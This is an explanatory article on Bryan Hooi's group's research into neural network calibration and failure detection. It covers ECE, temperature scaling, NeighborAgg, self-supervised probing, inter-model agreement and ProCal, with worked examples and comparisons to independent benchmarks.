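# Bryan Hooi's research on neural network calibration and uncertainty estimation

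## What calibration is and why it matters when a model is used

Bryan Hooi is an assistant professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore. He received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 under Christos Faloutsos, and much of his early work was on detecting anomalies in data, such as fake ratings and fraudulent accounts. According to his homepage, he aims to make machine learning more reliable and usable in a wider range of real settings. Since 2021, part of that work has examined how far people can rely on the probabilities that neural networks attach to their own answers.

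Hooi's doctoral students, chiefly Miao Xiong and Ailin Deng, led most of the papers. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) and *Trust, but Verify* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) study ways to detect a classifier's mistakes. In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) then found that classifiers tend to be more overconfident on unusual inputs. Hooi is the last author on all three, the usual position for a senior author. From mid-2023 the group also studied language models that state their confidence in words.

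### From logits to confidence

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For each photograph, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.84.

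Softmax returns positive numbers that sum to one whatever the logits are, so nothing in the computation ensures that the network is right 84% of the time when its confidence is 84%. That is an empirical matter, and calibration is the name for it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated classifier as one for which

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

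for every p between 0 and 1. Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct.

Nobody can check this equation for every value of p with a finite test set, because few predictions have exactly the same confidence. Researchers usually sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The table uses invented figures for 100 predictions.

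| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 65–85% | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 85–100% | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

ECE = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.13

On average, then, this model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 13 percentage points. Every gap here reflects overconfidence, but ECE takes absolute values, so it would be the same if the model were underconfident by the same amounts.

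ECE depends on the number of bins. With few bins, overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others in the same bin, which lowers ECE. With many bins, each holds few predictions, so its measured accuracy is noisy, and the noise raises ECE. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared image classifiers from a single family in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. After temperature scaling, the correction described next, ECE had a nearly linear relationship with classification error, but the number of bins determined whether that relationship was positive or negative. Small differences in ECE between papers that bin differently therefore mean little.

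### Correcting confidence and scoring it

Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides all the logits by its only parameter, the temperature T, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 84% to 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65 + 1) = 63%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The developer chooses the T that gives the true labels in held-out data the highest likelihood. Dividing by a positive number leaves the largest logit the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. The method is post-hoc, meaning it adjusts a trained network's outputs without retraining the network.

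Probabilities can also be judged by the Brier score instead of ECE. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, so lower scores are better. A confidence of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the prediction is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose a prediction has an 80% chance of being right. A stated confidence of 0.80 has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while overstating it as 0.95 gives a worse score of 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.18. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, gives the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome as an example of a loss that is not proper. Under that loss, a stated 0.80 has an expected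 score of 0.32 and a stated 1.00 has 0.20, so a forecaster does best by stating certainty for every event that is more likely than not. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat propriety as essential because without it the score rewards people for reporting something other than what they believe.

### Overconfidence in modern networks

The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing it would produce perfect calibration. In practice it often doesn't, and a paper by Guo and colleagues made this widely known. They compared LeNet, an older five-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5% against LeNet's 4.9%, and its average confidence was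 well above its accuracy. On most of the image and text datasets they tried, ECE was between 4% and 10%.

Guo and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to overfitting. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident about them, but that extra confidence isn't justified on new images. In one training run, they saw the loss on test images get worse while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, so the network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it chose the right class more often. The problem was easy to correct, at least on data like the training data. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and beat most of the more elaborate methods in the comparison.

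The 2017 finding does not hold for every network built since. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers and found that several newer families were both accurate and well calibrated, notably the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do not rely on the convolutions that ResNets use. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found the opposite error, underconfidence, in three later designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

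Hekler and colleagues also tested temperature scaling on images altered after the temperature was fitted, using blur, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy. The newer models' initial underconfidence helped offset this effect, but temperature scaling had removed it. At the highest severity, the temperature-scaled EVA model had an ECE 0.034 higher than the unscaled one. How well a fitted temperature works depends on how closely later data resemble the data used to fit it.

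*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the remaining miscalibration in language models as mostly overconfidence. *BAS* (2026) reports ECEs typically between 60% and 90% for five language models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. Post-hoc correction reduced them to low single digits.

### Calibration and failure detection

A calibrated model's confidence scores can still be useless for identifying its mistakes. Failure detection, also called failure prediction or misclassification detection, is the task of scoring predictions so that wrong ones rank below right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores have an AUROC of 0.5.

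Two toy models show how far apart the properties can be. Both are right on 80% of inputs.

The first model gives every input a confidence of 80%. Its predictions are right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But every prediction has the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a similar case in weather forecasting, where forecasts based on the historical record for a given date are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread their probability too widely to distinguish one year from the next.

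The second gives 99% confidence to each correct prediction and 95% to each wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But its confidences make no sense as probabilities, because the predictions at 95% are never right. With each confidence value in its own bin, its ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.198.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares 523 ImageNet classifiers and shows that choosing a model by accuracy alone can mean choosing one whose most confident predictions are less reliable. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better overall accuracy than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no cut-off on its confidence isolated a group of predictions with more than 95% accuracy, however small the group. For ViT-B/32-SAM, any cut-off that kept less than the most confident half of predictions gave more than 95% accuracy.

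The evidence is mixed on whether improving calibration also improves the ranking. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that many popular calibration methods made failure detection worse. For example, label smoothing, which trains a network on slightly softened labels instead of all-or-nothing ones, lowered a ResNet's AUROC from 90.8% to 81.9% on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. This is probably because such methods lower average confidence without regard to which predictions are wrong, which brings the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions closer together. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found similar harm on ImageNet.

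Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of their models, whereas Zhu and colleagues had reported that it did not help. The two studies used different networks and mostly different data, which may account for some of the disagreement. Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence only when there are more than two classes. As the temperature rises, confidence falls at different rates for an input with one close rival class and an input with many distant ones, so the two inputs can swap places.

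A good ECE is probably not evidence of good failure detection. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues for measuring failure detection explicitly, and Deng and colleagues do so, with separate experiments for misclassification detection and calibration.

### Deciding when to hand a case to a person

Both properties matter once someone has to act on a prediction. In medicine, the model commonly handles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a human, and Xiong and colleagues give this arrangement as a motive in both of their papers. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on such systems back to C. K. Chow's 1970 study of when a classifier should decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule for any number of classes. If the penalty is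 1 for an error and c for declining, the classifier declines whenever the top probability is 1 − c or less.

Suppose, with invented costs, that an error costs 10, a human review costs 1, and the reviewer is always right. Acting on a prediction that is right with probability p costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than the cost of review only when p is above 0.9, so the model should act without review only when its confidence is above 90%. If a model gives 95% confidence to predictions that are right 80% of the time, like the top bin in the earlier table, this rule allows it to act. The expected cost based on its stated confidence is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per case, but the actual average is 10 × 0.20 = 2, twice the cost of review.

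The same rule applied to the two toy models gives the following.

| Model, 80% accurate | Confidence when right / wrong | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, no ranking | 80% / 80% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Perfect ranking, overconfident | 99% / 95% | 0.198 | 1 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| Perfect ranking, calibrated | 100% / 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The calibrated model's confidence never passes the threshold when it lacks a ranking, so every case goes to review and the model saves nothing. The overconfident model's confidence always passes, and using that model costs twice as much as using no model. A model needs both calibration and a ranking to handle the 80% of cases it gets right and send the others to review.

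Raising the overconfident model's cut-off to 97% also reduces its cost to 0.2, without recalibration. This is a real argument for treating ranking as more basic than calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) similarly observes that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a probability falls on, so a single fixed decision never needs full calibration. But someone has to find the 97% cut-off by trial on labelled cases, and if the ranking is imperfect, that cut-off is right only for the costs they assumed. If an error costs 50 for some patients, the threshold for them is 98%, and a calibrated model can use it immediately. The threshold also depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, review effectively costs 1.5 and the model should act alone above 85%.

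This does not make calibration more important than accuracy. Minderer and colleagues computed costs of this kind for two classifiers from one family, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. When at most 70% of cases went unanswered, the more accurate model had the lower cost at every cost ratio they tried. However, the calibration difference was tiny, so the result may not apply to a 15-point gap just above the threshold, as in the example here.

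## 2021 to May 2023: detecting a classifier's mistakes

Temperature scaling and similar corrections use only the logits. If a network produces nearly the same logits for a photograph it classifies correctly and one it gets wrong, these corrections can't separate the two. Hooi's group therefore looked for other evidence about the input. Its three main papers on failure detection share the premise that a classifier's confidence is too often high when its prediction is wrong. They supplement that confidence with evidence from similar training examples, a second task, or a second network.

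Related work from the same years covers face recognition and anomaly detection. *Spherical Confidence Learning for Face Recognition* (2021) represents each face as a direction on a sphere and estimates how uncertain that direction is, since a blurred or partly hidden face could belong to many people. *Probabilistic Knowledge Distillation of Face Ensembles* (2023) separates uncertainty due to a poor image from uncertainty due to an unfamiliar kind of input. *CADET* (2022) corrects a bias in detectors that treat an input as anomalous when a network reconstructs it badly. These detectors tend to flag complicated normal inputs and miss simple anomalies.

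### NeighborAgg: evidence from similar examples

Xiong and colleagues assume that a prediction is more likely to be right if similar training examples have the same label. Their method, NeighborAgg, computes a score in five steps.

1. In each class, find the K training examples nearest to the input. For images, the distances are between feature vectors, the lists of numbers by which the network represents its inputs internally. For tables of data, they are between the original rows.
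2. Turn each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d), which is 1 for an identical example and approaches 0 for distant ones. Ten classes with K = 10 give 100 similarities.
3. Multiply the similarities by one learned matrix and the classifier's softmax probabilities by another. Each product has one number per class.
4. Pass both sets of numbers through a small network layer and a softmax, which gives a new probability for every class.
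5. Take the new probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. This is the score.

The learned parts come from held-out data, where training rewards a high probability for the true label. NeighborAgg is in effect a second, small classifier whose inputs are the neighbours and the first classifier's output. It never changes the original prediction, but the score drops when the second classifier favours another class. (The group's later method, ProCal, also uses neighbours, but to measure how unusual an input is.)

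Trust Score, an earlier method proposed by Heinrich Jiang and colleagues in 2018, uses only two distances. It divides the distance to the nearest example of any other class by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class. If the nearest cat is 0.5 away and the nearest other animal, a dog, is 1.0 away, a prediction of "cat" scores 2 and a prediction of "dog" scores 0.5. The formula has no learned parameters and ignores the softmax output, whereas NeighborAgg learns how much weight to give the classifier's output and the neighbours. On a dataset of satellite measurements, NeighborAgg tended to give the classifier more weight for the classes where it gave the neighbours less, with a correlation of −0.90.

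Xiong and colleagues report both AUROC and average precision for detecting errors. They compute average precision by sorting the predictions from lowest to highest score, finding the share of the list so far that is wrong at each wrong prediction, and averaging those shares. A random order gives an average precision close to the classifier's error rate. The table includes a competing method called TCP, which trains a network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.

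| Data and classifier | Measure (%) | Confidence | Trust Score | TCP | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterRecognition, logistic regression | Average precision | 61.3 | 86.9 | 74.9 | 97.2 |
| LetterRecognition, random forest | Average precision | 51.4 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 72.2 |
| LetterRecognition, neural network | Average precision | 39.6 | 32.3 | 25.6 | 65.8 |
| CardDefault, logistic regression | AUROC | 65.2 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
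| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | AUROC | 83.7 | 87.0 | 86.6 | 87.5 |

The most impressive figure, 97.2%, is for logistic regression, a simple classifier that can draw only flat boundaries between LetterRecognition's 26 classes. Neighbours probably help so much here because they show structure that the model can't represent. With the two more flexible classifiers, Trust Score did worse than plain confidence, while NeighborAgg stayed well ahead of both. Those results are better evidence for learning the combination than the first row is.

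On other datasets, the advantage is small or absent. On CIFAR-10, NeighborAgg leads Trust Score by half a percentage point, less than the standard deviation between runs (about one point). On CardDefault, a dataset of credit-card customers that records who fails to pay, TCP has a higher AUROC than NeighborAgg with logistic regression. Neighbours seem to carry little information there, since Trust Score does worse than every other method.

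Combining the two sources appears to matter, since versions of NeighborAgg that used only the neighbours or only the classifier's output did worse than the full method in tests on seven tabular datasets. The neighbour search is also fairly quick, taking 0.77 minutes for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on an ordinary processor, about as long as a ResNet-18 needed to classify them. The number of classes is a bigger concern, because with 1,000 classes and K = 10, the first matrix alone would have 10 million weights to fit on held-out data. The paper's three image datasets each have only ten classes.

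Xiong and colleagues also adapted the score to find wrong labels in a dataset, treating a label as suspect if it contradicts both the classifier and the neighbours. They proved an upper limit on the share of correct labels that the method will flag. They applied the method to 1.3 million Quora questions that people had marked as sincere or insincere, estimated that 3% of the labels (about 39,000) were wrong, and set the limit at 5%, which still allows about 63,000 false alarms. They judged that the 100 most suspect questions were sincere but marked insincere, although one of them, "What is a stock market and how do I club seals effectively?", seems insincere.

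### Self-supervised probing: evidence from a second task

Image recognition networks that can tell which way up an object is have usually learned features that also help to identify it. Deng and colleagues reasoned from this that if a classifier's features for a particular photograph don't show that it is upright, the classifier's answer about the object may be less reliable too.

To test this, they keep the trained classifier fixed and add a new final layer, the probe. They rotate training images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the probe to recognise the rotation from the classifier's features. The task is self-supervised, meaning it needs no human labels, because the rotation applied to each image is already known. A second probe learns to recognise shifts in position.

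Photographs are not rotated at test time, so the correct answer for a new one is "0 degrees". The probing confidence is the probability that the probe assigns to that answer. On three image datasets, classification accuracy rose with probing confidence. Photographs with low probing confidence often showed objects that were blurred, partly hidden or similar in colour to their background.

To detect failures, Deng and colleagues add a multiple of each probing confidence to an existing score, choosing the multiples on held-out data. Suppose a classifier gives two photographs a confidence of 0.90 each, and the multiple for the rotation probe is 0.5. If the probing confidences are 0.95 and 0.40, the new scores are 1.375 and 1.10, so the second photograph now ranks lower. These sums are no longer probabilities, but they can still be used for ranking.

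Calibration does, so there they let the probing confidence set a separate temperature for each input:

T = a₀ + a₁ × (rotation confidence) + a₂ × (shift confidence)

The method fits the three coefficients on held-out data. With the invented values a₀ = 2 and a₁ = −1, and without the shift probe, the two photographs get temperatures of 1.05 and 1.60. If both have the logits 3, 1 and 0, their confidences become 83% and 69%, whereas ordinary temperature scaling would give them the same confidence.

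The results cover three tasks.

- **Failure detection.** Deng and colleagues added probing to four existing scores on five combinations of dataset and network. AUROC rose in 17 of the 20 comparisons, but by more than one percentage point in only three. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it went from 90.6% to 92.1% when the starting score was confidence, and from 94.3% to 94.4% when it was Trust Score. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes, adding probing to confidence lowered AUROC for both networks.
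- **Out-of-distribution detection.** Here the aim is to recognise inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data. The gains were larger. With one set of unfamiliar scenes, AUROC for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rose from 85.3% to 89.7%.
- **Calibration.** ECE fell in all five combinations compared with ordinary temperature scaling, for example from 1.40% to 0.75% for the same ResNet-18. But temperature scaling had already brought it down from 4.31%. For both VGG16 networks, the gap in the worst bin grew.

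Probing is therefore a modest supplement to other scores, and its usefulness depends on the task. Deng and colleagues also tried a jigsaw task, in which the probe has to recognise how pieces of the image were shuffled. The probe learned this task poorly, so its confidence carried little information. A rotation task would presumably also fail for aerial photographs or microscope slides, which have no natural way up.

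### Inter-model latent agreement: evidence from a second network

Probing relies on the classifier's own features, as does NeighborAgg when applied to images. If the classifier represents a photograph badly, the photograph's nearest neighbours may be misleading too. In *Great Models Think Alike*, Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023) therefore compare the classifier with a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images. They measure how far the two models agree about which images resemble the input.

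Deng and colleagues compare an image's neighbours in the two feature spaces because they can't compare its two feature vectors directly. One network may represent an image with 2,048 numbers and another with 768. Even when the lengths match, the third number in one vector has no particular relation to the third in the other. Rotating a network's whole feature space and undoing the rotation in the next layer would change the vectors without changing any predictions. But the rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so an image keeps the same neighbours.

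The method ranks a pool of images, usually 10,000 from the training set, by similarity to the input, once in each feature space. The k images nearest to the input in the classifier's space count as relevant. The agreement score is normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search-engine research. It is high when the ranking in the other feature space puts the relevant images near the top. Each relevant image at position i in that ranking contributes 1 / log₂(i + 1), and dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a maximum score of 1.

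Suppose k = 2 and the classifier's nearest images are A and B. The second model ranks A first, C second and B third.

- A contributes 1 / log₂ 2 = 1, C contributes nothing, and B contributes 1 / log₂ 4 = 0.5. The total is 1.5.
- The best possible order, with A and B in the first two places, would give 1 + 1 / log₂ 3 = 1.63.
- The agreement is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92.

If the second model had put A and B in third and fourth place, the agreement would have been only 0.57.

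As in probing, the score then sets a separate temperature for each input, T = t + tₛ × agreement, with t and tₛ fitted on labeled held-out data. When tₛ is negative, greater agreement lowers the temperature and raises confidence. The pool itself doesn't need labels.

The table gives AUROC in percent for two classifiers, a ResNet-50-type network and a Vision Transformer (ViT). The last column averages the agreement scores from two pretrained models. The lower four rows test the classifiers on blurred CIFAR-10 images and sketches of ImageNet objects, which are unlike their training data.

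| Test data | Classifier | Confidence | Trust Score | Temperature scaling | With agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 94.2 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.1 | 97.4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 86.2 | 75.4 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet | ViT | 85.4 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
| Blurred CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 77.8 | 82.0 | 78.1 | 92.8 |
| Blurred CIFAR-10 | ViT | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
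| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet | 79.4 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ViT | 81.8 | 80.3 | 82.0 | 83.3 |

The 15-point gain on blurred CIFAR-10 is by far the largest in the table. For the same type of network on ImageNet, agreement added almost nothing to temperature scaling, and on the sketches it did slightly worse than plain confidence. This may be because the second model helps most when it handles the data much better than the classifier does. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that, among 23 pretrained models, those that detected failures best on a dataset also had the features that gave the most accurate nearest-neighbour classifier on it.

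If the second model is good enough, a simpler check would be to have it classify the image and see whether the two predictions match. None of the rival methods in the table uses a second model, so the comparison can't show whether neighbour rankings work better than that. The order of the neighbours matters little. Averaged over the datasets without distribution shift, AUROC was 92.67% with NDCG, 92.59% with a measure that counts shared neighbours but ignores their order, and 91.11% with plain confidence.

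Agreement is also weak evidence when both networks make the same mistake. Deng and colleagues prove a bound on the classifier's error when the two feature spaces match closely, but they assume that the second model is right. They find that models pretrained on the same data tended to give similar agreement scores even when their designs differed, so they recommend combining models trained on different data.

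### How strong plain confidence is in independent tests

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compares methods from several research fields on six groups of image data, including corrupted images and unfamiliar varieties of known classes. It scores each method by the error rate among the predictions that remain after filtering, averaged over every possible cut-off. This score reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the method ranks its predictions. No method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range of data. On wildlife photographs from camera traps, the averaged error rate was 6.2% with softmax confidence and 14.3% with TCP, the method that did better than NeighborAgg on CardDefault.

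Of the methods in that benchmark, the most similar to the group's is Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average for each class. With a ViT on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, it did worse than confidence (2.1% against 1.4%). It did better when the test included classes that were absent from training. Distances in feature space may therefore be more useful for recognising unfamiliar objects than for finding errors on familiar ones.

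The benchmark also shows how easily an experimenter can understate the baseline. Very high softmax probabilities round to exactly 1 in the usual 32-bit number format, which erases their order. For a ViT on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of plain confidence from 85.9% to 94.9%, a bigger gain than nearly all of those in the group's papers on CIFAR-10. Rounding can't explain the result on blurred images, though, because that classifier was a ResNet, and rounding had little effect on ResNets.

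Similarly, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) found in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* that none of the advanced scores they tried on six medical datasets was consistently better than softmax confidence.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and combined its confidence with a distance in feature space, much as NeighborAgg does. Confidence alone detected mistakes with an AUROC of 92.3%. Combining it with entropy, a measure of how widely the softmax probabilities spread, made almost no difference, and adding the distance to both lowered AUROC to 88.1%. The distance was crude, measured to a single average point per class, and the experiment used one network and one training run. Still, it shows that a learned combination can do worse than its best input alone. Gogulapati fitted the combination on 1,000 images, only 76 of which the classifier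 had got wrong. The fitting also maximised likelihood, as NeighborAgg's does, which is not the same as improving the ranking that AUROC measures.

The baseline in that study also casts doubt on NeighborAgg's CIFAR-10 result. Plain confidence reached 92.3% for Gogulapati's network but only 83.7% for Xiong and colleagues' network, which suggests that NeighborAgg had an easier baseline to beat.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score based on whether a prediction stays the same under small rotations, blur and other mild changes. On clean images it was worse than confidence for every family of networks, and it needed 8 to 15 times the computation for one of them. It helped when something had made the confidence misleading. With certain kinds of noise it ranked errors better than a score from the logits alone,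 and it was much better than confidence at recognising images that an attacker had altered to fool the network. The gain under noise did not extend to other kinds of change.

None of these four studies tested NeighborAgg, self-supervised probing or inter-model latent agreement, so the evidence for all three still comes from the group's own experiments. The case for another test is strongest for latent agreement, particularly on degraded images, because it uses information that the classifier doesn't have. A fair test would give the rival methods access to the second model too.

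## June 2023: overconfidence on unusual inputs and a way to correct it

In *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, Xiong and colleagues consider only how close an input's neighbours are, whereas NeighborAgg checked whether the neighbours' labels supported the classifier's prediction. They found that when a network gives the same confidence to an ordinary input and an unusual one, it is more likely to be wrong about the unusual one. A confidence of 80% can therefore be right on average but too high for unusual photographs and too low for ordinary ones.

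### Testing 504 classifiers for proximity bias

Proximity measures how close an input lies to other data:

proximity = exp(−mean distance to the 10 nearest held-out examples)

The distances are between feature vectors from the network's second-to-last layer. The proximity is 0.80 if the ten nearest examples are 0.22 away on average, and 0.20 if they are 1.61 away. The results change little when between 10 and 50 neighbours are used, but get worse with more because the neighbourhood is no longer local.

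Networks are both less accurate and less confident on low-proximity inputs, so their calibration depends on whether confidence falls as far as accuracy does. Xiong and colleagues define proximity bias as a difference in accuracy between high- and low-proximity inputs that receive the same confidence. They tested for it in 504 ImageNet classifiers from timm, a public library of pretrained image models.

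1. Sort the images into five equal groups by proximity and keep the highest and lowest groups.
2. Draw 10,000 images from each of these groups and pair each one with the image in the other group whose confidence is closest. Discard pairs whose confidences differ by more than 0.05.
3. Subtract the accuracy of the low-proximity images from that of the high-proximity images. The result is the bias index, and a rank-sum test checks whether chance could explain it.

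The difference was significant at the 5% level in over 80% of the models. It was still significant in 72% after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

These percentages may be somewhat too high because the rank-sum test treats all the images as independent. Each fifth of ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set has only 10,000 images, so pairing in both directions probably uses many of them more than once. But the finding doesn't depend on this test alone. A month earlier, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) reported the same pattern in *Beyond Confidence* using a different measure of how unusual an input is, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, even a simple logistic regression of the correct form is more overconfident on less typical inputs.

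Temperature scaling left the bias largely in place, as one would expect of a method that uses only the logits.

Overfitting may partly cause this overconfidence. On low-proximity images, accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher in training than in validation, compared with 0.6 points on high-proximity images. A network can memorise an unusual training image, and become confident about it, without learning anything that helps with other unusual images. The evidence is only a correlation, and Xiong and colleagues leave the mechanism to future research.

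Transformers had more bias than convolutional networks. But bias also rose with accuracy, and the least accurate models were mostly convolutional, so accuracy could explain part of the difference. Among the more accurate models, transformers such as DeiT and XCiT still had relatively high bias. This suggests that architecture has an effect, but the comparison comes from a scatter plot of models that also differ in size and training, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

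### How opposite errors cancel in ECE

Xiong and colleagues use an example to show why ECE can miss this problem. A classifier gives every input a confidence of 0.7. Half the inputs lie in a sparse region, with a proximity of 0.2, and the classifier gets 50% of them right. The other half lie in a dense region, with a proximity of 0.8, and it gets 90% of those right. Overall accuracy is 70%, so ECE is 0, even though the confidence is 20 points too high in the sparse region and 20 points too low in the dense one.

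Proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE) sorts predictions into 15 bins by confidence and splits each bin into 10 by proximity. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all 150 bins. In the example both gaps are 0.2, so PIECE is 0.2.

When both use the same confidence bins, PIECE is never lower than ECE. Within each bin, ECE averages the errors of the proximity groups and then takes the absolute value, while PIECE takes the absolute values before averaging. Errors of −0.2 and +0.2 therefore average to 0 in ECE but 0.2 in PIECE. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) points out that the same inequality would hold if PIECE split the predictions by any other variable. A PIECE higher than ECE therefore doesn't by itself show that proximity matters.

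PIECE can also miss proximity bias. If the classifier were overconfident by 0.3 in the sparse half and by 0.1 in the dense half, ECE and PIECE would both be 0.2. The bias index would be a better measure in that case, because it compares the two groups directly.

### ProCal's two corrections

ProCal adjusts the confidence from a network, or from another calibration method, and leaves the predicted class unchanged. It has two versions.

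Density-Ratio Calibration is for confidences that vary continuously, such as those from temperature scaling. It asks how common a given combination of confidence and proximity is among right and wrong predictions:

P(correct | confidence, proximity) = a × f₁ / (a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀)

This formula is Bayes' rule, where a is the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, f₁ is the density of that combination among correct predictions, and f₀ is its density among wrong ones. To estimate each density, the method places a small bell-shaped bump at every held-out example and adds up the bumps. It uses only two numbers per input because estimating densities over the hundreds or thousands of numbers in a feature vector would take far more data.

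In the example, a is 0.7. The sparse half contains 36% of the correct predictions and 83% of the wrong ones, so a sparse input gets 0.7 × 0.36 / (0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.83) = 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.9 for a dense input. With perfect density estimates, the method therefore recovers the true probabilities.

Bin-Mean-Shift is for methods that output only a few distinct confidence values. It sorts held-out examples into bins by confidence and proximity, then shifts each new confidence by part of the gap in its bin:

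new confidence = old confidence + λ × (bin accuracy − bin's mean confidence)

Setting λ to 1 would close the whole gap, but some bins have too few examples for their measured accuracy to be reliable. Xiong and colleagues therefore use λ = 0.5. This moves the sparse half from 0.7 to 0.6 and the dense half from 0.7 to 0.8.

| Method | Sparse half (50% right) | Dense half (90% right) | PIECE | Brier score |
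|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Density-Ratio, ideal case | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Bin-Mean-Shift, λ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Suppose the classifier acts alone when its confidence is above 0.65 and otherwise defers to a person. Without correction, it accepts every case and gets 30% of them wrong. With either correction, it defers the sparse half of the cases to a person and gets 10% of the rest wrong.

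The partial correction isn't enough at some thresholds. At 0.55, Bin-Mean-Shift would still accept the sparse half, and at 0.85 it would defer the dense half, where the classifier is right 90% of the time. Density-Ratio Calibration would ideally lead to the right decision in both cases.

Both versions also improve the ranking in this example, raising AUROC from 0.5 to 0.74.

Xiong and colleagues prove that, in binary classification with enough held-out data, Bin-Mean-Shift lowers the Brier score by the mean squared gap between accuracy and confidence in the bins, so it does not make the score worse. In the example, the reduction is 0.2² = 0.04, which takes the score from 0.21 to 0.17. The proof uses λ = 1. For other values, the same algebra gives a reduction of λ(2 − λ) times the squared gap. At λ = 0.5, that is three quarters of the full reduction, or 0.03.

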